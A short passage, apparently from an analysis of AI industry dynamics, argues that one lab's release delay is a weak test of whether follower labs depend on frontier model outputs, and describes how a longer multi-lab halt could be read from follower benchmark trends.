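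The real delay is a much weaker test, because only one company is delaying and followers can still learn from newer models by OpenAI and Google. They can also learn from Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in early November and which is probably about 8 points ahead of K3.1 Pro. The frontier usually takes nearly seven months to advance that far, so even a follower that depended entirely on frontier outputs could keep improving well into 2027.

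The release halt could be more informative if it lasted and other leading labs joined it. A follower's score might then level off near that of the best public model, as the strong form of the pause claim predicts, or keep rising past that level. If it kept rising, researchers could compare its pace before and during the halt. They would need to look at coding and agentic work separately from mathematics, where followers already have good ways to train without a teacher.
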